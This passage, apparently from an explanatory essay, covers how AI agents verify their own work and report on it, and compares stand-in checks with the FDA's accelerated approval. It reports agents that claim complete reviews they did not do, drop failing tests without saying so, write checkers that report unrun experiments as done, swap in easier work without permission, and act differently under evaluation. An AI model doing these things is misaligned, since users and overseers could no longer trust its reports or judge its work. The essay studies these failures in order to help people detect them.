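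### Controls on a check

Some methods show developers when an agent's self-made check is too weak, and others make the check less likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

#### The test must fail on the unrepaired code

Before changing the code, the agent runs its new test on it. In the payment example, the unchanged code must produce two charges. This rules out a test that passes whatever the code does or one that never reproduces the reported fault.

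In Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), the agent writes tests from a bug report, and the system uses only those that fail on the unpatched code. Out of 52 real software problems, the system solved 28 with one model, up from 24, and 34 with another, up from 29. But Sengupta ran each setup only once, and the system also used other mechanisms, so the gain can't be credited to this rule alone.

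A test may fail on the old code for an irrelevant reason, such as calling a function that doesn't exist yet. Almost any test of a new feature will fail this way, so the control then gives little evidence that the test is sound. A failure also shows only that the old code's result differs from the expected result, which may be wrong.

Running tests on the old code can also show whether a failure existed before the agent's changes. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 367 stages ended with a failing test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those stages. The other explanations may have been true, but the agent hadn't checked them.

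#### The check must catch planted faults

A developer can deliberately add small errors to the program, such as reversing a comparison or skipping a step, and count how many the tests catch. This method, called mutation testing, exposes tests that run the code but hardly check the result.

Tests with a high score can still miss important faults. Sion and April had an agent build three small services and write its own tests. The tests caught a median of about 95% of simple, automatically generated code changes across the services. But on one service, they missed two subtler planted faults in all five runs. One fault tied the key that prevents duplicate payments to a login session instead of to the user, so a customer who logged in again could pay twice. The agent's own code handled this correctly, but none of its tests covered it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed.

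Planted faults also can't represent a missing feature, because there is no code to alter. And if the agent plants faults in its own program, it treats that program as correct. Tests based on the same misreading of the task as the program can then catch every planted fault without revealing the misreading.

#### Removing the new work must make the check fail

After finishing, the agent disables the part it was asked to build and reruns the check, as Ma and colleagues did with the resizing code. They disabled all 12 unused library functions, and the test results never changed, so the tests had not been checking those functions.

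*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) used a similar control on tests written by three coding agents, replacing the function under test with an empty stand-in. The share of tests that still passed was lowest in Python, higher in C++ and highest in Rust. Claude Code had the highest share on average, and typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as people did. A large set of passing tests can therefore include many that check nothing.

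This control would have exposed the unused libraries because it shows whether the pass depends on the delivered part. Running the test on the old code, before the work began, could not have done so. But someone has to choose the right part to remove. If Ma and colleagues had disabled the code in the demonstration page, the tests would have failed and the products would have looked sound. A test may also fail only because the program crashes without the removed part, which shows that the part is necessary but not that it works correctly.

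#### Expected results come from outside the agent

The agent can take expected results from a source it didn't write, such as an older program, recorded responses or worked examples in the documentation. If the agent guesses wrong about one of those cases, the test then fails instead of passing.

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rewrote standard utilities without access to the originals. One was make, which builds software by following a file of instructions. All the agents' tests passed, but the new make could initially build little more than a simple C program. When the researchers used it to build real software, they found missing and incomplete features that took about another week to finish. The agents had derived their tests from the same specification as the code, whereas the real software relied on features its developers had chosen for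 their own reasons.

An outside source covers only some cases, and the agent may choose the ones it already handles. The source may also be wrong or out of date, and an older program's output reflects that program's bugs. If the agent can rerun the outside examples while it works, it can revise its work to fit them too, as happened with the 222 tests.

#### A separate author writes the check

Another agent can write the check from the original request without reading the code or the first agent's conversation. Sion and April planted 46 faults across their three services and compared the builder's tests with those of a verifier that used the same model in a fresh conversation. The verifier wrote tests from the specification, then read the code and added more. Its tests caught 95% of the faults on average, compared with 85% for the builder's. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on 1,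 and the same on 34. Using a separate verifier made no difference on one of the services.

A verifier from another provider caught only 85%, no more than the builder's own tests. The second model may have been worse at the job, so this doesn't show that using a different model is pointless. The study also didn't test shared misreading, since all of the builder's programs were correct. The verifier helped because it tested cases that the builder hadn't.

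Having separate agents write the code and the tests leads to false alarms. Only 0.7% of the verifier's tests demanded behavior that the correct program did not have, but one failing test is enough to block a release, and the verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The original count was 14 because a defect in the software that ran the tests made many valid tests fail. The builder noticed the defect in one run and refused to change its code.

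Having a separate author write the tests is also the best answer to revision, provided that the builder can't run them while it works. Sion and April's builder received examples of failures but not the test code. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for software in commercial use, in which a fresh evaluator follows sealed test instructions without knowing how the feature was built. Roy adopted it after 38 unit tests had passed on a feature that didn't work at all. This is one practitioner's account of their own system, but the worked example suggests why the arrangement should help. If the separate author tests just one of the two unchecked behaviors, the test rejects 30% of the damaged repairs and raises the reliability of the rest from 49% to 70%.

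#### A sound test of the wrong requirement

Even a check that satisfies most of these controls can be useless if it tests the wrong thing. In the earlier example, the agent prevents a payment request from being charged twice, but the company meant an order.

| Control | Result for the agent's test |
|---|---|
| Run it on the old code | Fails as it should, because the old code charges twice after a timeout |
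| Plant a fault that changes the key on a retry | Catches it |
| Remove the new retry code | Fails as it should |
| Take the expected result from the provider's documentation | Passes, because the provider ignores a repeated key |
| Have a separate author write the test | Depends on what the author receives |

If the separate author is given the first agent's summary ("no request is charged twice"), it will probably write the same test as the first agent. If it is given the company's own words, it may notice the word "order" and test what happens when the page is reloaded, or it may make the same mistake.

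The agent may also ask questions about the specification. When Sion and April's verifiers worked from the specification before reading any code, they raised at least one question about it in 91% of runs. On one service, they asked about ambiguities that the researchers had left on purpose and the builder never mentioned. In the payment example, the useful question is whether a payment after a reload belongs to the same order. The company has to answer it, because the answer isn't in the code or the provider's documentation.

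## What the agent reports afterwards

A user usually learns about an agent's checks from its final report, which can mislead even when the checks were sensible. In the payment example, the agent forced a timeout against its imitation provider and saw a single charge. It could describe that result in several ways.

| Report | What the company would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| "Payments verified." | The agent sent payments through the live service. |
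| "All payment tests pass." | The repair passed tests that would have exposed a fault in the live service. |
| "The simulated service accepted the payment and charged once. I did not test the live service." | Someone still has to test the live service. |

The evidence is the same in every row. "Payments verified" is false, as was "verified end-to-end" for the revenue workflow that an agent never ran. "All payment tests pass" is true but leaves out that the agent wrote both the tests and the provider. After reading either report, the company might release the repair immediately. From the last report, the company would know to make a real payment first.

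Anyone with the agent's record can check whether it tested the live service, but checking whether the repair works requires observing real payments. Researchers have therefore found it easier to measure false claims about what an agent did than false claims that it succeeded.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

An agent overclaims when it reports work or checking that its record shows it didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a set of tasks called OverclaimBench. In each task, an agent reviewed a folder of files, wrote a one-page brief and described how much it had reviewed. The researchers compared that description with the transcript, which recorded everything the agent's tools had returned.

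The five tasks were a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a release decision for payment software, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next round of work. Each task contained 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. All the files in a task fit in each proprietary model's context window.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. They counted a file as opened if the agent, or another agent it had delegated work to, saw at least one line found only in that file. This standard is lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that met it for every file had still read less than half of the lines. When an agent had skipped files, a language model judged whether its report disclosed this.

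| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't disclose it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning that they had skipped anything. That rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 would have looked like the most honest model if the researchers had counted only false statements, because it falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs. But in another 54, it didn't mention the skipped files.

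In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them "in full". In another, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a module shows that the code is well formed, and an agent can do it without reading the code. A user could easily take the statement as a claim to have reviewed everything.

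Claude Opus 5 gave a much better report on one of its incomplete proof reviews. It wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it called a group of 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The misses came from unread evidence, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and only 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to find. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could look further.

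Smyth and colleagues also tested delegation in 1,200 more runs with six of the models. When they required agents to delegate part of the reading to other agents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Agents became no more honest about what they had left out, and the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reviews still fell, from 276 to 183, because agents did more of the work and left fewer reviews incomplete.

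### How far the result extends

OverclaimBench measures claims about reading files. The agents had access to everything they needed and didn't have to invent a substitute test, so the 80.4% figure can't be used to estimate how often an agent would describe a simulated payment as a real one. The figure does show that a user can't rely on an agent's account of its own work, even when the agent's record contains an accurate one.

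The tasks were also deliberately demanding, because smaller and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete reviews, although consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Serious cases appear to be much rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language models to look for agents that oversold their success in real coding sessions, and found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organization that ran the study. A case counted as severe only if the behavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences, so these percentages exclude milder misstatements. Unlike the 80.4%, they are also shares of all sessions, including those where the agent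 had nothing to hide.

### Whether agents know that their reports mislead

Smyth and colleagues call a report an overclaim if the agent's record contradicts it, whatever the reason, and they make no inference about intent. The contradicting evidence had been in the agent's context, so the agent could in principle have consulted it when writing the report, but this doesn't show that it did.

An agent may also fail to notice that its report is false. In a follow-up to the proof review, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a defective step. In some runs, the model approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line, but described the step in its correct form. They suggest the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the one in the file.

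In one case from Zhang's study, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. Just before writing its report, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed one failing test. It then reported "Integration Tests Converted", with a check mark, and didn't mention the removal. One case can't show how often agents leave out information they have.

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on training, but did not test either. Graders may reward a convincing summary because they can't tell whether the agent did the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, in which case training never taught them to distinguish doing the work from claiming it. Neither explanation requires an agent to intend to deceive.

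Some outside evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To reduce such claims in a later model, GPT-5, OpenAI included impossible tasks in its training and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work but still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped anyway, since nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. A model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped part of a long but possible one.

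### Reports about tests and experiments

*SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) describes an example closer to the payment case, because the agent did run a check. A user asked Google's Gemini CLI to write tests for part of a software library and to maximize coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The agent reported that the tests had been "generated and verified". When the user then asked about coverage, the agent replied that the tests ran about 42% of the lines and 31% of the branches (the alternative paths the program can take at each decision), and that the code needed more testing.

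The agent had verified that the tests ran successfully, but the user had asked for high coverage. It supplied the missing figure as soon as the user asked, so it could easily have included it in the report. Gu and colleagues chose this example to introduce the problem, and it doesn't show how often agents do this. Their experiments suggest that the agent often stops early. When a supervising program kept directing it to continue or to analyze untested code, its tests achieved 32.3% higher line coverage than when it worked alone.

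Scientific papers written by agents contain more serious misstatements. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions for success. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, producing 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. A single violation was enough to fail, but many papers had several defects.

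| Defect | Papers affected, of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results of the method used for comparison are misreported | 15 |
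| Results written into the code appear as computed results | 2 |

The 68 false claims of completed work come closest to counting reports of checks that never ran, but they also include claims about experiments and other work. Some of the mismatches between paper and code may be substitutions, where an agent described one procedure and ran another. The published counts don't list unrun checks or substitutions separately.

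The researchers also read the records of 64 runs themselves, which gives more direct evidence about the agent's checks. In 58 runs, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 21 runs, it replaced required work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison.

In one of these runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The checker reported "41/41" complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on that figure in later reviews of its work.

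The total of 114 depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, which was also one of the nine models tested and had the best results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from a different company grade a sample of 30 papers using the original instructions. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, though it ranked the developers in the same order.

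Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand to find out where the unsupported numbers came from. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run, so the agents had usually attached a real number to the wrong claim rather than invented one.

This makes the errors hard to detect automatically. A program that only searched the agent's files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues added in their fault experiments relied partly on such a search. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also examines whether the text around a number identifies the right source. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but they could also trace most of the numbers it failed to certify, so an uncertified number isn't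 necessarily false.

### Later models

Newer models seem to make fewer false claims of completion. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had improved in this respect, based on an automated audit of its behavior published in September 2026. But the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false if it judged the harm to be low.

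Audits can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, discusses Anthropic's own figures. In 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, researchers' tools for reading the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how this awareness changes the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how much to discount the audit.

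The study by Lee and colleagues provides independent evidence of improvement. False claims of completed work appeared in 11 of the 15 papers by Claude Opus 5 but only 2 of the 15 by Claude Opus 5.5. Both models worked on the same problems in the same harness, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The count also fell for OpenAI's models, from 4 papers for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra, but that difference could easily be chance, and Astra judged its own papers. Claude Opus 5.5 still failed the overall integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. OverclaimBench did not include either of the newer models, so it is unclear whether they also report skipped files more honestly.

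### What an adequate report contains

A user needs to know what outcome the agent was aiming for, what check it ran and what that check couldn't observe. For the payment repair, an adequate report might read:

- Outcome wanted: no customer pays twice for the same order.
- Check run: I forced one timeout against a simulated provider, which I wrote from the provider's documentation. It recorded one charge.
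- Not covered: the live provider, customers who reload the page, and two copies of the service retrying at once.
- Status: not verified on the live service. Someone with credentials needs to force a retry there and count the charges.

If the agent states the outcome, the company can correct a misunderstanding, such as confusion between an order and a payment request. The company can also judge how much independent support the test has if it knows who wrote the simulation. The agent should identify the run that produced each measurement it reports, because a real number from the wrong run is otherwise hard to spot.

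An agent can list only the gaps it knows about. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 accurately disclosed which parts of a system it had only skimmed, but it missed the planted defect in a file it had read. Honest disclosure helps a user decide where to look further, but it doesn't improve the check itself.

The agent's instructions must also allow "not verified" as a result. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in AI research systems, includes a prompt that forbids an agent from "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". If the data is unclear, the agent must make reasonable assumptions and proceed. It could add a warning to its report, but the task ends only when it has written a report with results and figures.

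Scale AI's *clinicare bench*, which tests agents on medical cases, allows "indeterminate" to be a correct verdict, with one version for missing evidence and another for complete evidence that supports more than one reasonable conclusion. An agent repairing the payment service could likewise distinguish between having no access to the live service and having run a live test with an ambiguous result, because the company would need to respond differently to each.

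Whoever grades the agent has to know when "not verified" is the right answer. If every such report earned credit, an agent could avoid work by saying it couldn't check. For the agent that rebuilt the revenue workflow, "not verified" would have been honest, but the user could still have expected it to run the workflow because it had a tool for doing so.

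## When a stand-in check is acceptable

An agent that reports its work as "not verified" leaves the user to decide whether to use it anyway. In the payment example, customers are being double-charged every hour, so the company might reasonably release the repair tonight without knowing whether it works, and make a real test payment in the morning.

Whether to act on work that has passed only a stand-in check depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do. The size of that harm is not evidence that the work succeeded, so a user can have good reason to act on work that the agent should not yet call a success.

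### Accelerated approval

American drug regulators have a procedure for acting before the evidence is complete. During the AIDS crisis, patients could not wait for trials long enough to show whether new drugs extended life. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint while the company collects the rest of the evidence. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) sets out the main rules:

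- The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
- It must affect a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", or an early clinical measure that is reasonably likely to predict a later benefit.
- The company must run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit.
- The FDA may withdraw the approval if the trial fails to verify the benefit, if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, if other evidence counts against the drug's safety or effectiveness, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly.

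"Reasonably likely" is a lower standard than the one for a validated surrogate, which can support regular approval. But the FDA accepts this weaker evidence only until it can get better evidence, and it says no one should consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

In late 2022, Congress required the FDA to set the conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug, and required companies to report their progress about every 180 days. Congress also created a faster procedure for withdrawal and allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval. In *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA says it generally intends to require this. To count as under way, the trial must have a realistic completion date and have started enrolling patients,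 and the company's progress must give good reason to expect the trial to finish on time. Starting before approval matters because patients have little reason to risk receiving a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. The FDA may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a trial that can't start until an outbreak occurs.

The law is binding, but the FDA's 2024 guidance on applying it was still a draft in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

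According to the FDA's *Project Confirm*, which tracks these approvals for cancer drugs, the drug's label must name the endpoint behind the approval and say that continued approval may depend on "verification and description of clinical benefit" in a confirmatory trial. Doctors can therefore prescribe the drug even though no one has claimed that it helps patients live longer or feel better.

### What became of the drugs

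*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), the best-known follow-up study, examined approvals from 2013 to 2017 and counted each pairing of a drug with a type of cancer separately. Of the 46 pairings with more than five years of follow-up, 20 (43%) had shown a benefit to patients. Confirmatory trials had shown no improvement in survival or quality of life for 19 (41%), and results were not yet available for 7 (15%), according to Maestro Database's (2024) summary of the paper. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22% of the 46 from the market, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

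Even a drug that moves to regular approval may not have been shown to help patients. Of 48 such conversions in the study, 29 (60%) again relied on surrogate measures. But a drug that fails its confirmatory trial may still be useful. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes any difference in survival harder to detect.

Newer figures suggest the FDA has become stricter. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) report that the FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 more after that, mostly by asking companies to withdraw voluntarily. When the maker of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, contested its withdrawal, the process took 30 months. Under the new procedure, the FDA removed Pepaxto, a drug for a blood cancer, seven months after proposing to do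 so.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdraw a cancer drug fell from 9.5 years in the period up to 2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods are when the FDA approved the drugs, part of the fall is automatic, because a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have taken nine years to withdraw.

### Critics and defenders

Defenders of accelerated approval point to the patients who would otherwise have died waiting. The FDA estimates that accelerated approval has made cancer drugs available a median of 3.1 years earlier. One study that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite credits early access with 263,000 additional years of life among 911,000 cancer patients, or about three and a half months each on average. Drugs approved this way include early HIV treatments and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukemia. A speaker at a National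 Academies workshop said that some patients "do not have time to wait" and are willing to risk taking a drug that may not work.

Critics mostly object to how the FDA uses the procedure. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, found no published trial-level validation of the surrogate for 36 of 55 cancer approvals that relied on one. They would allow a surrogate only if it has been validated, or if the disease is dire or rare and has few treatments. In either case, they would require a trial measuring survival or quality of life to have finished recruiting patients first. They also doubt that surrogates save much time, because a company can use the faster endpoint to test its drug in patients at an earlier stage of disease, where the trial takes just as long but the market is larger.

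Several approvals support the critics:

- **Exondys 51** treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which the body makes almost none of a muscle protein. Key FDA staff thought that raising the protein to at least 10% of its normal level would be reasonably likely to help. The drug achieved less than 1%, and the FDA approved it anyway in 2016. The company has missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.
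- **Elevidys**, a gene therapy for the same disease, failed on the main measure in its confirmatory trial. Treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points on placebo. The FDA granted full approval for children who could walk, because families valued gains on secondary measures such as how quickly a child could stand up. Several patients later died of liver failure.
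- **Aduhelm** is a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA's advisers judged its clinical results too weak for regular approval, and the agency then granted accelerated approval based on a surrogate. Three of the advisers resigned.

In my payment example, the equivalent of the Aduhelm decision would be to release the repair because it passed against the imitation provider, even though a live payment had given a discouraging result.

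The record supports enforcing the compromise more than abandoning it. Everyone involved expects some drugs to fail, and the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed often cited the withdrawal of bevacizumab for breast cancer as an example of the procedure working. The more serious failures were late trials and approvals left in place after bad results. A federal inspector found in 2022 that 35 of 104 unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule.

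Regular approval based on a surrogate can be worse, because it usually carries no duty to verify the benefit afterwards. Over the past two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were of this kind and extended existing drugs to new uses, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A user treats an agent's work similarly when they accept a passed stand-in check as final.

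### Three positions for agents

One view is that an agent that can't run the real verification should stop and say so, and never offer another check in its place. The best reason is that a wrong result may look just like a right one, whereas anyone can see that a result is missing. The rule also doesn't rely on agents to judge their substitutes well or describe them honestly, which they often fail to do. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude from their climate systems that "unknown" must be an allowed answer, and that an agent should refer a question to the people responsible for the data when the documentation doesn't settle it. The agent could still run its own tests to find mistakes, as long as it didn't count a pass as verification.

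One option is to **substitute and disclose**: the agent runs the best check it can and tells the user which check it replaced. This preserves useful evidence and leaves the decision to someone who knows how much harm a delay would do and will bear the consequences of a mistake. An oncologist quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) gives doctors similar advice about drugs with only surrogate results: "You can provide the data you have, but you shouldn't overpromise." But a disclosure helps only if someone reads it before acting.

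**Stand-in checks are acceptable within a validated class of use.** If a developer has compared many checks of one kind with real results, the agent can use that kind without asking each time. This is the only position that relies on a measured error rate, and it still works when an agent produces more reports than anyone can read.

Bowel cancer screening is a good example from medicine. Trials had shown that an older test for blood in the stool reduced deaths. Health services then replaced it with a newer test that had no mortality trial of its own, as Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*. More people took the newer test, a larger share of its positive results were correct, and doctors understood well how the growths it detects turn into cancer. Webb and colleagues treat this as an update to a proven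 test. They would not extend the same trust to a new kind of screening, because it might find cancers with a different outlook, and they recommend that trials using an earlier endpoint keep counting cancer deaths.

Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a climate research experiment in which agents attempted seven hydrology tasks. Their first-attempt success rate was about 5% when they wrote their own code and 82% when they could use only validated tools. The experiment measured correct answers rather than the reliability of checks, but it suggests that limiting agents to approved methods can help.

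#### A reversible code change

Suppose an agent speeds up a page in a company's internal reporting tool. It can't reach the full database, so it tests the page on a small sample. If the new version causes problems, an employee can restore the old one in a minute.

Stopping would waste useful work and do little to protect the company. For a single change, disclosing the stand-in check is enough, because the employee can open the page and look. If the agent makes hundreds of such changes a month, nobody will read every disclosure, so validating the check for this class of change becomes more attractive. This is also relatively easy, since employees soon find out whether each change worked.

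#### An analysis with missing data

One of the agents that Kuznetsov and colleagues studied lost access to a high-resolution version of a climate model partway through an analysis. It used an alternative and accurately recorded the change in its log. Repeated runs of the same model are often interchangeable, but replacing one version with another changes what the combined result means. Someone who saw only the result would not have known about the switch.

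When real verification is unavailable, an agent can use a stand-in check if the check is defensible and the agent discloses it alongside the result. If the substitute can't answer the question, as when an agent has only monthly averages and needs to count hot days, the agent should stop. A validated class of substitutes is hard to define because the same data may suit one question and not another. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that a single simulation may be adequate for estimating average climate but useless for regional extremes.

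#### An irreversible action

Suppose an agent has to delete duplicate customer records permanently and can test its program only on invented records. The agent should stop and ask first, because telling the company about the weak test after the deletion would be pointless. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend asking first for any action that is costly, changes a system's state or has legal consequences. A validated class could justify going ahead only if its error rate were extremely low.

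The agent can often avoid the problem by changing the action. If it archives the records for 30 days before deleting them, the company can undo a mistake, and the situation becomes much more like the case of the reporting page.

Disclosure is the best default of the three positions. An agent should stop when the substitute can't test what needs to be verified, or when nobody could undo the damage from a mistake. Once a class of checks has a good enough record, a developer can relax the requirement to disclose each one.

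### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of waiting

How good a record has to be depends on the costs. A user should act on a pass only if:

Pr(error | pass) × cost of an undetected error < cost of waiting for real verification

Suppose an undetected error would do 50 units of harm and waiting would do 5. If an agent's own check has the average reliability of such checks, a pass raises the chance that the work is right from 50% to 70%. The expected harm from acting is then 0.30 × 50 = 15, which is more than 5, so the user should wait. If the chance starts at 90%, a pass raises it to 95.5%. The expected harm from acting is then 0.045 × 50 = 2.25, which is less than 5, so the user should act.

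The two options have the same expected loss when the chance of error is 5/50, or 10%. A team that uses a scored test can adopt this ratio as its maximum risk. In Schultzberg's main example, where the limit is also 10%, the score has to rise by 2.36 points if its standard error is 0.5 and by 5.18 points if its standard error is 2. A team with a noisier test can therefore release fewer changes at the same level of risk.

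The result also depends on how the agent reached the pass. If an agent always revises until its check passes, and its finished work is right 90% of the time, the pass adds no information. The chance of error stays at 10%, so the expected loss is exactly 5 and the user gains nothing by acting early.

Acting before a real test can be worthwhile if the test follows soon enough to limit the damage from an error. Suppose the 5 is entirely the cost of delay, and the company can test the payment repair the next morning and undo it if it fails. If this reduces the cost of an error from 50 to 15, even a 30% chance of error has an expected cost of 4.5, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the company should act tonight. Accelerated drug approval depends on the same reasoning, so a late confirmatory trial undermines it.

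If no real test will ever be possible, the user must choose between acting without one and not acting at all. The risk of acting is then weighed against the value of the work the user would otherwise give up, and nothing will limit the damage from a mistake.

The rule is only as good as its estimates of the losses involved. The person who benefits from speed may not be the one harmed by an error. Accelerated drug approval, for example, lets a company earn revenue sooner, while patients bear the side effects. The user should therefore set the estimates, including losses that fall on others, instead of leaving the agent to guess.

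The agent can't use the same calculation to decide what to report. If the loss from an error would be only 10, acting on work with a 30% chance of error is reasonable, because the expected loss of 3 is less than 5. But an agent that called such work successful would be wrong 30% of the time. If the loss would be 5,000, even a 1% chance of error is too high to act on, because the expected loss is 50, although the agent could honestly report that "this very probably works".

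### How many passes to audit

The most direct way to estimate how often work that passes the stand-in check is wrong is to run the real verification on a random sample of passed work and count the failures. If the true error rate among passed work is *e*, the probability that *n* random audits find no errors is (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of 5%, 60 audits would find no errors only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A company that finds no failures in 60 audits can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 5%.

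| To show that the error rate is below | Audits needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an error costs 50 and waiting costs 5, the company can act when the error rate is below 10%, so a rate below 5% is low enough. One failure in 60 audits raises the upper limit of the estimated error rate to about 8%, which is still acceptable. Two failures raise it to just over 10%, and the company should go back to waiting. For an irreversible action where an error would cost 5,000, the error rate must be below 0.1%, and the company would need about 3,000 audits without a failure to show that. Few companies will have that many comparable cases, which is another reason to make the action reversible.

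A good check can also fail a small audit. If its true error rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 60 audited cases without a failure. The company should decide in advance how many cases to audit, because an auditor who can stop at any time may stop during a lucky run. The result applies only to the class of work the company sampled. The company also has to keep auditing, since the check may stop predicting success without visible sign.

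A few real outcomes can also correct a biased stand-in. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that predict a patient's future health from measurements such as heart recordings. Researchers would estimate a treatment's effect by comparing the predictions from before and after it. This works only if the treatment doesn't change how the measurements relate to later health, and testing that assumption requires real outcomes.

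When that assumption is doubtful, Dean and colleagues use a small number of real outcomes to estimate the bias and remove it. Suppose the model predicts an average improvement of 12 points, but overestimates improvement by 4 points on average in the patients whose outcomes are known. The corrected estimate is 8. A developer could similarly correct the average success rate estimated from an agent's checks, though the correction would not show which individual passes were wrong.

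### Conditions for accepting a stand-in

A user can reasonably act on a stand-in check if the costs favor acting and six conditions hold:

1. Real verification is truly unavailable, or would cost more than the risk justifies.
2. The user accepts the substitute, and does so before any action that would be hard to undo.
3. The agent fixes the check before it revises the work.
4. The check can fail, and someone has seen it fail on work that is wrong.
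5. The report names the errors that the check can't detect.
6. Someone has arranged the real test and can reverse the work if it fails.

Experiments with agents most strongly support the requirement that a stand-in check be able to fail. In these experiments, many tests still passed after researchers disabled the code those tests were supposed to cover. A developer can confirm directly whether a particular check can fail.

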